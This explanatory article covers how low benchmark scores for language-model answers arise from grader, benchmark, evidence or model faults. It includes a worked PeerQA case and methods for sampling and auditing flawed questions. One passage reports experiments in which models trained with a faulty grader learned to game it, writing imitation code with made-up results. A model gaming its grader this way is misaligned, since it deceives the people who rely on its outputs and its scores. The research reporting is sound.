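# Error taxonomies for language-model answers: telling evaluation failures from reasoning and evidence failures

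## How an answer is scored, and where a low score can come from

Error analysis of language-model answers means reading the answers that received low scores and working out why each one scored low. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can produce new text, including answers to questions. Researchers test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, each with a reference answer that counts as correct. A grader compares the model's answer with the reference and returns a score. The grader may be a line of code, a formula for text similarity, a test script or a second language model.

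Published results are averages of these scores. A result of 60% means the model is wrong 40% of the time only if every low score comes from a mistake by the model. In *PeerQA*, Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych (2025) found that correct answers were the largest group among the lowest-scoring answers they read. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends an error analysis for every new benchmark, because the benchmark itself may need changing if the failures do not correspond to a lack of the ability under test.

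### One question, from start to score

In an invented example, a model receives the question "Why did the town close the Milbeck footbridge in 2019?" and a paragraph from a council report: "Inspectors found corrosion in two suspension cables in March 2019. The council closed the bridge that week." If human annotators marked this paragraph as the support for the reference answer, it is gold evidence. In many working systems, a search component called the retriever picks the text instead. The model then writes, "The council closed it because inspectors found that two of its cables had rusted." The reference answer is "corroded cables". The grader takes the model's answer and the reference answer and returns a number.

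PeerQA has the same structure on a larger scale. Its questions come from peer reviews of scientific papers, and the papers' authors highlighted the evidence and wrote reference answers. Three different graders score the models' answers.

### What the graders measure

The simplest grader is exact match, which gives 1 if the answer and the reference are the same string and 0 otherwise. The footbridge answer gets 0. So does "the FBI" when the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) describes a sentence containing "September 8, 2010" that failed against the reference "8 September 2010". *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) checked answers by hand and found that exact match severely underestimated accuracy, mostly because correct answers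 were written differently from the reference.

Containment, a common relaxation of exact match, accepts any answer that contains the reference string. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared the two rules on 141 human-labeled answers. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Containment rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

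Word-overlap metrics give partial credit. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that sequence has L words, the reference has m words and the answer has n words, then recall is L/m, precision is L/n, and the usual score, F1, is their harmonic mean, 2L/(m + n). The footbridge answer has 14 words and shares one, "cables", with the two-word reference, so it scores 2/16, or 0.125. The wrong answer "corroded railings" scores 2/4, or 0.5. Only the wrong answer passes the cut-off of 0.3 that *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) adopted from earlier work, even though the footbridge answer is right.

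Many low scores are due to an answer's length. *The Illusion of Progress* found that, in one of its test settings, answers of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently scored below 0.3, regardless of their accuracy. *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (2026) relies mainly on recall, because precision and F1 penalise correct answers for being wordy. Recall removes the length penalty, but it gives the right and wrong answers in the footbridge case the same score of 0.5. None of these measures gives credit to a correct answer that shares no words with the reference answer. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) points out that "The early Polish state" scores zero against "Poland".

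Learned alignment metrics replace word counting with a small trained model. AlignScore, one of the three graders in PeerQA, was trained on text pairs from seven tasks, including paraphrase and fact verification. As described in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore splits the source text into chunks of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences. It estimates how well each chunk supports each sentence, keeps the highest score for each sentence, and averages those scores. To get a yes-or-no grade, *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) applies a threshold of 0.5 to the average.

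Because only the best single chunk counts, a correct sentence that joins an inspection on page 2 to a closure on page 40 may not be fully supported by either passage. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five factuality metrics on 11 datasets and found a similar bias against answers that draw on distant parts of a source and against heavy paraphrase. The score also depends on the comparison text. In PeerQA, GPT-4o's answers from gold evidence averaged 0.64 on AlignScore against the evidence paragraphs and 0.12 against the authors' written answers, although not every question has both kinds of comparison text.

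A script can check answers that have a formal structure. Programming benchmarks run the model's code against tests, and a test can require more than the task did, such as a function name that the instructions never mention. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The causes included overly strict tests and tests that covered too little and so passed incomplete work.

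Scripts that grade mathematical answers compare expressions, and they can reject a correct answer written in a different form. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a rope-tension problem where the model answered P/(3√6) and the reference was √6P/18. The two are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 shows, but the script awarded 0. Such rejections can be very common. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models re-grade 226,000 mathematical answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. Both models accepted 38.5% of them. The checker had usually rejected these answers because of ordinary words in the answer, formatting, or notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. A manual check of 200 of the accepted answers found one mistake.

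A language model can also act as judge, returning a verdict when given instructions, the question, the reference and the candidate answer. It can treat "rusted" and "corroded" as equivalent, which none of the string rules can. It tends to reject correct answers that are less specific than the reference, such as "because of corrosion" for the footbridge. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on legal answers with human ratings and found agreement in 88.3% of cases. In 10.8% of cases, the judge rejected an answer that the humans accepted, which made up more than a quarter of all its rejections. In the other 0.9%, it accepted an answer that the humans rejected.

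A judge's stored knowledge can also interfere with its grading. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced reference answers with wrong ones and tested whether judges still graded by the reference. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so this weakness may matter less with newer judges. A judge that follows the reference faithfully, however, also inherits its omissions. In Feng and colleagues' study, reference-based labels counted 26 factually correct answers as wrong. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, while judges with independently retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

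The same team ran its graders on 384 new human-labeled answers. The table shows the average score that wrong answers received and the average amount by which correct answers fell short of 1. Zero is ideal in both columns.

| Grader | Credit to wrong answers | Shortfall on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Word overlap (token F1, which ignores order) | 0.069 | 0.666 |
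| Containment of the reference | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| BEM, a learned answer-equivalence model | 0.395 | 0.153 |
| Language-model judge, yes or no | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| FactForm, the team's own judge with retrieved facts | 0.073 | 0.082 |

Most of these graders are too strict, so their low scores deserve more suspicion than their high ones. BEM, however, is too lenient, which makes its high scores the more doubtful ones.

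### Five causes of the same zero

The grader is only one possible source of a low score on the footbridge question. Under exact match, every case in the next table scores 0.

| Class | What happened | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation error | The model wrote that two cables had rusted, which is correct. | The grader |
| Benchmark error | The reference is "flood damage", the cause of an earlier closure. | The question or the reference answer |
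| Partly correct answer | The reference is "corroded cables and a cracked tower"; the model named only the cables. | The scoring rule or the model, depending on what the question asked for |
| Insufficient context | The supplied paragraph gives the cause only as "the defect described in section 2", and section 2 is missing. | The retriever or the choice of evidence |
| Reasoning error | The paragraph blames the cables and mentions a flood in passing; the model answered "the flood". | The model |

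Ansari and colleagues count an error against the model only when the problem is well posed, the reference is correct and the answer is still wrong. A benchmark error is a wrong reference, inconsistent conditions, ambiguity, or a missing assumption that a solver could not infer unambiguously from the question. Baumgärtner and colleagues use "insufficient context" for cases where the model needed more text to interpret the evidence, for instance because an abbreviation was not explained. They define a partly correct answer as a correct answer that lacks details present in the reference. Their definition does not specify whether the question called for those details, so the label alone does not establish what was at fault.

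Some questions score zero because there was no answer to grade. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) separates wrong answers from refusals by the provider's safety filter, responses that hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and technical failures of the test software. It counts only wrong answers as model errors.

### Why the class matters

A repair aimed at the wrong class of error achieves little. A better retriever doesn't help if the answer was already correct, and a more capable model will still lose marks if the reference answer is wrong. The right repair can differ even between benchmarks in the same subject. On PHYBench, a set of physics problems, Ansari and colleagues attributed 40 of 56 rejected answers to the grader, so a better comparison method would recover most of them. On UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, they attributed 18 of 22 to the benchmark and only three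 to the grader. Their reviewers disagreed over the grader and benchmark labels more often than over any other pair, so the split between the two is less certain than their total. Baumgärtner and colleagues expect that additional retrieval would recover many of the errors classed as insufficient context.

Scores also affect deployment decisions. A system may answer only when its stated confidence clears a threshold, and developers choose the rule for computing this confidence by checking it against graded answers. In the pilot by Feng and colleagues, at a threshold of 0.8, rules chosen with exact-match grades withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than the model's raw confidence did, but only eight more wrong ones. On new questions, the measured harm was much smaller, and its margin of error included zero.

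Grading errors matter more when the scores are used to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a prompt, a grader scores each, and training shifts the model towards the answers that score above the group's average. If the grader wrongly rejects every correct answer in a group, all scores are 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Xu and colleagues found that early in training, a rule-based checker marked every answer wrong for 50% of prompts, while language-model graders did so for 35%.

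Ansari and colleagues warn that optimising on flawed benchmarks risks penalising correct reasoning and reinforcing incorrect behaviour. Experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the second risk is more serious. Two small models were trained on arithmetic with deliberately faulty graders. When the grader rejected correct answers that used a certain formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and later performed nearly as well as with a sound grader. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", progress stalled below that level. When the accepted word was "python" instead, performance collapsed to near zero because the models started writing imitation code with made-up results. The experiments covered only one arithmetic task, but the finding is especially relevant to benchmark errors because a wrong reference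 answer makes the grader both reject the right answer and reward a wrong one.

### Fault and kind of mistake

"Error analysis" can mean two kinds of classification. One sorts errors by where the fault lies, which may be in the grader, the benchmark, the supplied evidence or the model. The other starts from the assumption that the model is at fault and sorts its mistakes by type, such as miscounting or confusing two people with the same name.

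*Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) sorts responses that scored below 60 into seven categories of failure. An annotator read each response, along with the record of the model's searches, and assigned it one category. Unsupported inference, where the model guessed from partial matches, made up 24.8%, and entity confusion 9.3%. The rest were retrieval failure, misunderstanding of the question, incomplete answers, calculation errors and empty output. These categories are useful to someone who wants to improve a search agent, but none covers a faulty reference or a grader's mistake. Because every low-scoring response must fit one of them, the annotator would have to classify a correct answer with an unfair score as a model failure, most likely as an incomplete answer.

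Evaluators should therefore first establish whether the model is at fault for a low score, and then classify only the model's own errors by kind. *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, sets aside refusals, cut-off responses and technical failures, and then reports that 73% of the remaining wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Ansari and colleagues likewise corrected the benchmarks before looking for patterns in what GPT-5.6-Sol still got wrong. One pattern was answering a related question instead of the one asked. When asked for the sum of certain symmetry factors, the model correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but each time reported the sum of their reciprocals.

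## A worked case: 80 low-scoring answers about scientific papers

In the PeerQA study, Baumgärtner and colleagues read 80 low-scoring answers and sorted them into seven classes according to where the fault lay. They published an example of each class, so readers can check the labels. The answers came from GPT-3.5, a 2023 model that OpenAI has long since replaced, so the results are of little use for judging current models, but the method is still worth studying.

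### From reviewers' questions to the lowest 80

Baumgärtner and colleagues extracted every sentence ending in a question mark from a set of peer reviews, which gave them 17,910 questions. A language model rewrote the questions to make sense outside the review, and manual filtering left 12,546. The team then emailed the reviewed papers' authors. Those who took part highlighted the relevant passages in the published paper and wrote an answer in their own words, or marked the question as unanswerable. This produced 579 annotated questions about 208 papers.

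One reviewer, for example, asked whether the annotators of some test sets were native English speakers. Baumgärtner and colleagues show on their project page that the author highlighted two passages, one about a pilot and one about the main evaluation. The author answered that all three annotators in the pilot and six of the nine in the main evaluation were native speakers.

The papers' authors wrote the reference answers, and some included information that wasn't in their papers. Some also wrote much less than others. The team therefore compared each model answer with three texts: the author's answer, a version of it that GPT-4 had rewritten using the paragraphs highlighted as evidence, and those paragraphs themselves. ROUGE-L and AlignScore used all three texts. Prometheus-2, a language-model judge, used the first two and gave marks from 1 to 5. Each model answer therefore had up to eight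 scores.

The scores often conflicted. Among six model configurations working from gold evidence, GPT-3.5 had the highest average ROUGE-L and AlignScore against the authors' answers but the lowest average Prometheus score. Its AlignScore averaged 0.14 against the authors' answers, 0.32 against the rewritten ones and 0.56 against the evidence, although these averages do not all cover the same questions. The team also rated 100 answers by hand, and AlignScore's rank correlation with those ratings was only moderate, at 0.449.

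For the error analysis, the team took the questions that had both highlighted evidence and a written answer, and gave GPT-3.5 the evidence. They ranked its answers by their lowest score on any metric and read the bottom 80. The dataset contains 267 such questions, but the analysis may have used fewer because the software that extracted text from the PDFs missed some of the highlighted passages. The published Prometheus averages are consistent with a pool of 245. If so, the 80 answers make up about a third of the pool and include more than a few extreme failures.

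Sorting by the minimum ranks each answer by its lowest score, so an answer with seven good scores and one terrible score ranks below an answer with eight mediocre ones. It is unclear from the published description whether the team first converted the scores to a common scale. If they didn't, the ranking would depend almost entirely on ROUGE-L and AlignScore, because those scores never exceed 1 and Prometheus scores are never below 1.

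### Seven classes and 81 labels

Baumgärtner and colleagues define the classes as follows. They report only percentages, and the counts in the table are conversions.

| Class | Definition | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation error | The answer is correct, but at least one metric gives it a low score. | 43.75% | 35 |
| Partly correct | The answer is correct, but the author's answer has additional details. | 12.5% | 10 |
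| Reasoning error | The answer is wrong: the model reaches a different conclusion from the author. | 10% | 8 |
| Implicit evidence only | The answer is wrong, and the evidence only implies the correct one. | 7.5% | 6 |
| Insufficient context | The answer is wrong because interpreting the evidence requires more of the paper, such as the meaning of an abbreviation. | 11.25% | 9 |
| Insufficient evidence | The highlighted passages do not contain enough information to answer the question well. | 12.5% | 10 |
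| Insufficient free-form answer | The author's answer only points to a place in the paper. | 3.75% | 3 |

The shares add up to 101.25% and the counts to 81. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because every share is an exact multiple of 1.25%, which is one answer in 80. Either one answer received two labels or one of the figures is too high. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion below.

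The footbridge question from the previous section, where the context was insufficient because section 2 was missing, also helps to distinguish the other evidence classes. If the council report mentioned only that the bridge reopened after workers replaced two rusty cables, the cause of the closure would be implicit. The evidence would be insufficient if the highlighted paragraph covered only the cost of the closure.

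### Checking the labels against the examples

The example of an evaluation error comes from a paper on detecting objects in images. The reviewer asked what the phrase "train the detector head online in a single stage" meant (the original also contains a mathematical symbol). The detector head is the part of the network that locates and names objects. According to the author, the phrase meant training the box coordinates and class labels for all boxes jointly, rather than cropping each box and passing its features to a separate model. GPT-3.5 answered that the head learns together with everything else, with no offline step of its own, which the evidence supports.

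This answer's ROUGE-L score is about 0.18, below GPT-3.5's average of 0.24. Its longest common word sequence with the author's answer has seven words, and the two texts have 37 and 40 words, so the score is 2 × 7 / (37 + 40), or 14/77. Calling this an evaluation error is defensible, but a stricter reader could have called the answer partly correct because it leaves out the coordinates and class labels. Where the line between these two categories is drawn affects the study's largest count, the 35 evaluation errors.

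The example of a partly correct answer is harder to defend. It concerns the "aging effect of smiling", or AES, a finding that people judge a smiling face to be older than a neutral one. When people estimate the average age of a group of faces from memory, however, they judge smiling groups to be younger. The reviewer asked whether the term covers both findings. The author answered that it refers specifically to smiling making a person look older, while GPT-3.5 answered that it refers to both.

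This answer omits no details but adds a claim that the author's answer rules out. In the evidence, too, the name belongs to the first finding, and "In contrast" introduces the second. "Reasoning error" would be a better label. The answer's ROUGE-L is still about 0.42, more than twice that of the correct answer about the detector head, because it repeats most of the author's wording before making the error.

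The example of a reasoning error is GPT-3.5's answer to a question about combining two kinds of image data. A depth map records how far away each point in a scene is, and a normal map records which way each surface faces. The evidence passage describes two ways to combine them. One is to stack the maps and train a single network on both. The other is to train two networks and merge their pseudo labels, which are the boxes each network proposes as training material for the next phase. According to the last sentence of the passage, the authors merged pseudo labels, but GPT-3.5 described stacking.

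This answer is wrong, although the evidence was sufficient. The question made the mistake more likely. It asked how the maps were combined for training the network "in phase 1", and stacking is the only one of the two methods that combines them at that point. The method the authors used merges them after the first phase. The answer's ROUGE-L score is about 0.18, the same as for the correct answer about the detector head.

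The label on the insufficient-context example, which concerns speech synthesis, is also open to dispute. The reviewer asked whether the languages used to train the non-baseline models overlapped with German. The author replied that the pretraining languages did not overlap, and that only the data for fine-tuning, the shorter second stage of training, was in German. GPT-3.5 answered yes and named a German dataset.

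According to the highlighted passages, these models were first trained on eight languages from two named sources, then fine-tuned on 30 minutes of German speech. The passages also list the languages in those sources, and German is not among them. This seems to be enough for a careful reader to reach the author's answer, which suggests a reasoning error. The question could also be at fault. Fine-tuning is a form of training, so "yes" is correct under a literal reading.

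The example for implicit evidence contains a mistake. The question was whether combining colour images with depth and normal maps improved performance on "smaller classes". In both the preprint and the published conference paper, the author's answer and the model's answer are identical statements that there was no significant improvement. A model answer that matches the reference exactly cannot be wrong by that reference, so either one of the two texts is misplaced or the label is wrong.

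The text is probably GPT-3.5's, because it opens by restating the question, as the model's answers do in most of the other examples. According to the evidence, the gains on small objects were too small to make up for losses on larger ones. This implies some gains, so the author's missing answer may have been a qualified yes. That would fit the class, but nobody can confirm it from the published table.

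In the example of insufficient evidence, the reference answer and the prompt both contributed to the failure. A reviewer asked whether a model could learn the parameters of the BLOSUM matrix, a standard table of how readily one amino acid replaces another in related proteins, instead of using precomputed values. The highlighted passage reports only what happened when the researchers removed the matrix. In the reference answer, the author explained what the matrix was for and added that larger datasets make it unnecessary, which does not answer the question either. GPT-3.5 answered with a flat no.

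Nothing in the supplied text supports the answer "no". A good answer would have said that the passage does not settle the question, but the prompt was to read the paragraphs and answer the question, with no option to decline. When the team allowed the reply "No Answer" in a separate test, GPT-3.5 with gold evidence declined about half of the 383 questions for which authors had highlighted passages. The prompt therefore probably contributed to some of the wrong answers in this class.

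In the example for the final class, a reviewer asked about a system's architecture, and the author replied that two figures depicted it. Graders cannot sensibly score a text-only model against that answer. Here too, the table gives the same sentence for both author and model.

### Dividing the counts by fault

The seven classes can be regrouped according to what would need repair.

| Where the fault lies | Classes | Answers |
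|---|---|---|
| Grader | Evaluation error | 35 |
| Supplied evidence | Insufficient context, insufficient evidence | 19 |
| Reference answer | Insufficient free-form answer | 3 |
| Model | Reasoning error, implicit evidence only | 14 |
| Undecided | Partly correct | 10 |

The count of 14 failures attributed to the model could be lower or higher. Baumgärtner and colleagues note that some of the implicit cases required expert knowledge of the field. If a model should not need such knowledge, only the eight reasoning errors count against it. Counting every partly correct answer as a failure would instead raise the total to 24. If all nine insufficient-context cases also turned out to be reasoning errors, like the one about German, the total would be 33, still less than half of the 80 answers.

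The ten cases of insufficient evidence could also belong in other categories. Baumgärtner and colleagues describe them as cases where the evidence does not entail the author's answer. If the missing information is somewhere else in the paper, the author highlighted too little, and a search of the whole paper might find it. If only the author knew the information, no retriever can find it, and the question should have counted as unanswerable. The published counts do not separate these two cases.

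The 35 evaluation errors come from several metrics combined, so they don't give the error rate of any one grader. Every answer in the bottom 80 had at least one low score, so any correct answer among them automatically counted as an evaluation error. For example, an answer that Prometheus and ROUGE-L both rated highly would count if AlignScore rejected it. A team that relies on a single metric would need to rank the answers again by that metric alone and reread them, and could find a much smaller share of false rejections.

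### The best score for each correct answer

Baumgärtner and colleagues also looked at the highest score each of the 35 correct answers received. For 91% of them, which must mean 32, the most favourable metric placed the answer above the 50th percentile. They conclude that using different metrics with different comparison texts is a plausible approach and catches the alleged failures.

The finding shows that a low minimum score is weak evidence of a wrong answer. Nearly all of these correct answers scored comparatively well on another metric. An evaluator with several metrics could therefore treat a large gap between an answer's best and worst scores as a reason to read the answer.

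The 91% result may be little better than chance, so it does not show that evaluators should grade by the best score. With eight scores, each answer has eight chances to land in the upper half. If the scores were independent, even a random answer would do so at least once with a probability of 1 − (1/2)⁸, or 99.6%. The true baseline must be lower, because the real scores are correlated and the team selected these answers for having at least one low score. But even four independent scores would give a probability of 94%, and three would give 88%.

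The study does not report how many of the 14 model errors the best metric also placed above the 50th percentile. The rule would be very useful if the number were only two, but if it were 13, the best score would not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. The smiling-faces answer is a bad sign, because its ROUGE-L of 0.42 is far above the model's average even though the answer contradicts the author. The answer about stacking the maps could also score well against the evidence, since it repeats the description of the rejected method almost word for word.

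A percentile is also only a rank. An answer above the 50th percentile scored better than half of the others on that metric but may still fall below the passing threshold. AlignScore averaged 0.14 against the authors' answers, so many answers in the upper half would probably fail a cut-off of 0.5.

### Conditions behind the breakdown

The 80 answers come from one model, and a stronger model would probably make fewer reasoning errors. The share of evaluation errors among its low-scoring answers could then rise even if the graders stayed the same. The 43.75% also applies only to the lowest-ranked answers; the team did not classify the rest.

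Using gold evidence also ruled out retrieval failures. The retriever that Baumgärtner and colleagues chose found, on average, 67% of the relevant paragraphs in its top ten results. When GPT-3.5 worked from those ten paragraphs instead of the gold evidence, its average AlignScore against the evidence fell from 0.56 to 0.44. An error analysis of those answers would need a class for failed retrieval, and the shares of the other classes would shrink.

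The error labels are the least certain part of the study. The main text does not report how many people assigned them or how often they agreed, although it does report agreement on sorting the questions by type. The answers covered subjects as different as protein modelling and speech synthesis, and judging whether they were correct often required knowledge of the field. At least two of the seven published examples, those about smiling faces and German, could reasonably be labelled differently, and the published examples are presumably among the clearer cases.

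## Choosing which answers to read

Reading answers closely takes time, so evaluators usually read only a sample. What their percentages mean depends on how they drew it.

| Sample | What it can estimate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring tail | The share of each class within the tail | Everything above the cut-off |
| Random sample of failures | The share of each class among all failures | Wrong answers that passed |
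| Questions failed on every attempt, or by every model | The share of each class within that group | Faults that cost only some attempts or models a point |
| Answers on which two graders disagree | How many more mistakes one grader makes than the other | Mistakes the graders share |
| Stratified sample that includes passing answers | Error rates for all answers, after weighting | Rare classes, unless the sample is large |

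A random sample of a model's failures is the natural choice for a breakdown, because every failure has the same chance of being selected. The PeerQA breakdown instead covers only a tail of the distribution.

Reading the answers on which two graders disagree shows which grader made fewer mistakes, but not how many either made in total. If both graders return pass or fail, exactly one of them is wrong about each of these answers. Suppose they disagree on 15 answers out of 100, and a reader sides with grader A on 11 of these and with grader B on four. Grader A then made seven fewer mistakes than grader B on the whole set, because wherever the graders agree, they are both right or both wrong.

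### Tails are rich in faults

A question that every model fails may be very hard, or its reference answer may be wrong. As models improve, they solve more of the hard questions but still fail the faulty ones, so faulty questions make up a growing share of those that every model fails. The answers to these questions are therefore worth reading. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, sent every question that no model had solved back to the question's authors for another review.

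*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compared such questions with easier ones. They ran twelve models on 3,076 multiple-choice questions from four medical benchmarks, then had a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit 612 of the reference answers. The auditor did not see the models' answers or which group a question came from. A second reviewer was instructed to defend the published answer, and an answer stayed flagged only if this reviewer also rejected it.

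| Group | Questions audited | Flags that stood | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 | 61% |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| All twelve models solved (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0% |

The 125 flags that stood amount to 4% of all 3,076 questions, although the first group alone would suggest that most of the reference answers are faulty. The true share may be higher, because 1,076 questions were in none of the three groups and nobody audited them. Only 18 of the 65 flags in the first group were for a plainly wrong reference. Most of the others were for ambiguous questions or for a second answer that was equally defensible. No clinician has checked the flags.

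The same caution applies to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, an audit of a benchmark of software repair tasks. OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. So at least about 16% of the whole benchmark (0.276 × 0.594) has this flaw. A better estimate would require reading some of the other tasks.

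The most detailed measurement of this effect comes from image classifiers, not language models. Guo (*Hard or Mislabeled?*, 2026) used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Other researchers had already relabelled its 50,000 validation images by hand, so Guo could count the wrong labels directly. The label was wrong for 11.1% of all images, 28% of the images that one standard classifier got wrong, and 61% of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong.

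Guo relates these figures with the formula θ = πc/f. Here f is the share of images that every chosen classifier fails, θ is the share of those images with wrong labels, π is the share of images with wrong labels in the whole set, and c is the share of all wrong labels found among the unanimous failures. For the 66 classifiers, c = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, or about 0.21. Reading only the unanimous failures would turn up wrong labels at more than five times the rate in the whole set but miss about four fifths of them. The failures of the single classifier contain about 63% of the wrong labels, but there are many more images to read.

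Guo found a similar pattern in VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about pictures with ten human answers each. Fewer than half of the annotators had given the official answer on 19% of all questions. Among the questions that all six tested models failed, that share rose to 66%. These figures measure disagreement among people, which is not always an error. The exact rates do not carry over from one dataset to another. A curve fitted to ImageNet predicted that 46% of the unanimous failures on a newer image set would have wrong labels, but the measured figure was 67%. Evaluators of language models can expect the same tendency, but they have to measure its size on their own questions.

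### Reading only failures can only raise the score

In this invented example, a grader has marked 100 answers and a careful reader knows which ones are really correct.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passed | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Grader failed | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

The reported score is 60%. An evaluator who reads only the 40 failures finds 12 false rejections and raises the score to 72%. The true score is 63%, because nine of the answers that passed are wrong (false acceptances). If there had been 15 false acceptances, the true score would be 57%, lower than the reported one, and the audit would still have produced 72%.

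Rechecking only failed answers cannot lower the score, however carefully it is done, because a failed answer can only stay failed or become correct. Dropping failed questions with faulty references has the same effect, since it removes only failures from the total. The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues examined only apparent model errors, so it is one-sided in this way. Such an audit can show that a grader is too strict, but it cannot produce a corrected score without separate evidence that false acceptances are rare.

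The remedy is to sample passing answers as well. Suppose the evaluator reads 20 of the 40 failures and finds six correct, then reads 20 of the 60 passes and finds 17 correct. Pooling the 40 answers would give an accuracy of 23/40, or 57.5%. That is too low, because failures make up half of the sample but only 40% of all the answers. Weighting each group by its real size gives 0.4 × 6/20 + 0.6 × 17/20 = 0.63, or 63%.

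Nananukul and Kejriwal used a balanced sample to check their language-model judge, which graded answers that models wrote without seeing the answer choices. A licensed veterinarian reviewed 25 answers that the judge had accepted and 25 that it had rejected. The veterinarian agreed with all 25 rejections and 24 of the acceptances, and rated the remaining acceptance borderline. Reviewing only the rejections would not have tested whether the judge was too lenient.

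Groups can also be sampled at different rates, as long as every answer has some chance of selection and the evaluator corrects for the unequal rates. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples more heavily from groups where the labels are uncertain and weights each finding by the inverse of its chance of selection. The evaluator can check the estimate after every answer and stop once it is precise enough. Doing this with an ordinary confidence interval would make the stated confidence too high. On 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya, the method typically needed 603 checks to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method that also allows early stopping. The reduction could be quite different for language-model answers.

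### Finding suspect questions statistically

If many models have answered the same questions, the pattern of their scores can show which questions to read first. On a sound question, stronger models should do better than weaker ones. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) flagged questions where a model's success had little or no positive correlation with its success on the others. Reviewers then read the top 50 flagged questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those questions had a real flaw.

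Some of these flaws were in the grading. In one arithmetic problem with prices in dollars and cents, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models that used the question's notation were marked wrong. No single statistic detected all the known faults in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, built a more elaborate version of this idea. Item response theory comes from educational testing and describes how the chance of a correct answer depends on the ability of the person taking the test. Here, the test-takers are models and the curve for each question is

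P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

P is the probability that a model's answer matches the reference, and θ is now the model's ability. The question's difficulty is b, and a sets how steeply the curve changes. A very weak model matches the reference with probability c, for instance by guessing, and a very strong one with probability d. If the reference is wrong, d should be low. The audit has five steps:

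1. Collect the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, and record whether each one matches the reference. Three of the benchmarks are ordinary multiple-choice tests. In the other four, the model picks the best of two or more responses.
2. Set aside 1,822 questions on which the most common answer was tied or invalid, or every text-generating model gave the same answer. These cannot separate strong models from weak ones.
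3. Estimate each model's ability from the 16,300 questions on which better models clearly tended to do better, then keep these abilities fixed. This limits the influence of faulty questions on the ability scale.
4. Fit two curves to each of the remaining 19,164 questions. With d = 1, the curve rises towards certainty as ability increases. With d = 0, it falls towards zero.
5. Compare how well the two curves explain the answers. If the falling curve fits better, flag the question, and read the flagged questions in order of how much better it fits.

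In a simplified example of the last step, a weak, a middling and a strong model answer a question, and only the weak one matches the reference. The rising curve gives them match probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the falling curve gives 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The observed pattern then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.012 under the rising curve and 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.378 under the falling one, so the question is worth checking. Land and Bikel use the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities, averaged over the models.

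One question flagged in this way asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but the reference answer is 150, and 240 is not among the choices. The newer benchmark copied the mistake from an older one.

The method flagged 874 questions. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or subjective (more than one answer was acceptable), compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Among the top 200, leaving out subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled. The method still catches only a little over half of the suspect questions. It flagged about 710 of them (81% of 874) and missed about 550 (3% of 18,290).

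These figures also depend on labels from another language model, GPT-5.4, which was given other models' arguments for and against each reference. The method looks for questions where strong models disagree with the reference, so a mistake those models share could count as a success. Land and Bikel reviewed the most strongly flagged questions by hand and found that GPT-5.4 had caught many real faults but sometimes defended a reference when the question was subjective.

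A flag can also mean that a question has a tempting wrong answer. Stronger models reason their way to that answer, while weak models guess and are sometimes right. Land and Bikel suspect this of six flagged questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, although they assumed that the reference answers were correct and did not check them. Flagged questions should therefore be read by a person rather than corrected automatically.

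The method works best with many models. With all 114, 98% of the top 100 flagged questions were mislabelled (again leaving out subjective ones), but with only seven models this fell to 71%. A team with few models could instead rank questions by how many of the strongest models missed them, which did slightly better than the method when there were so few models.

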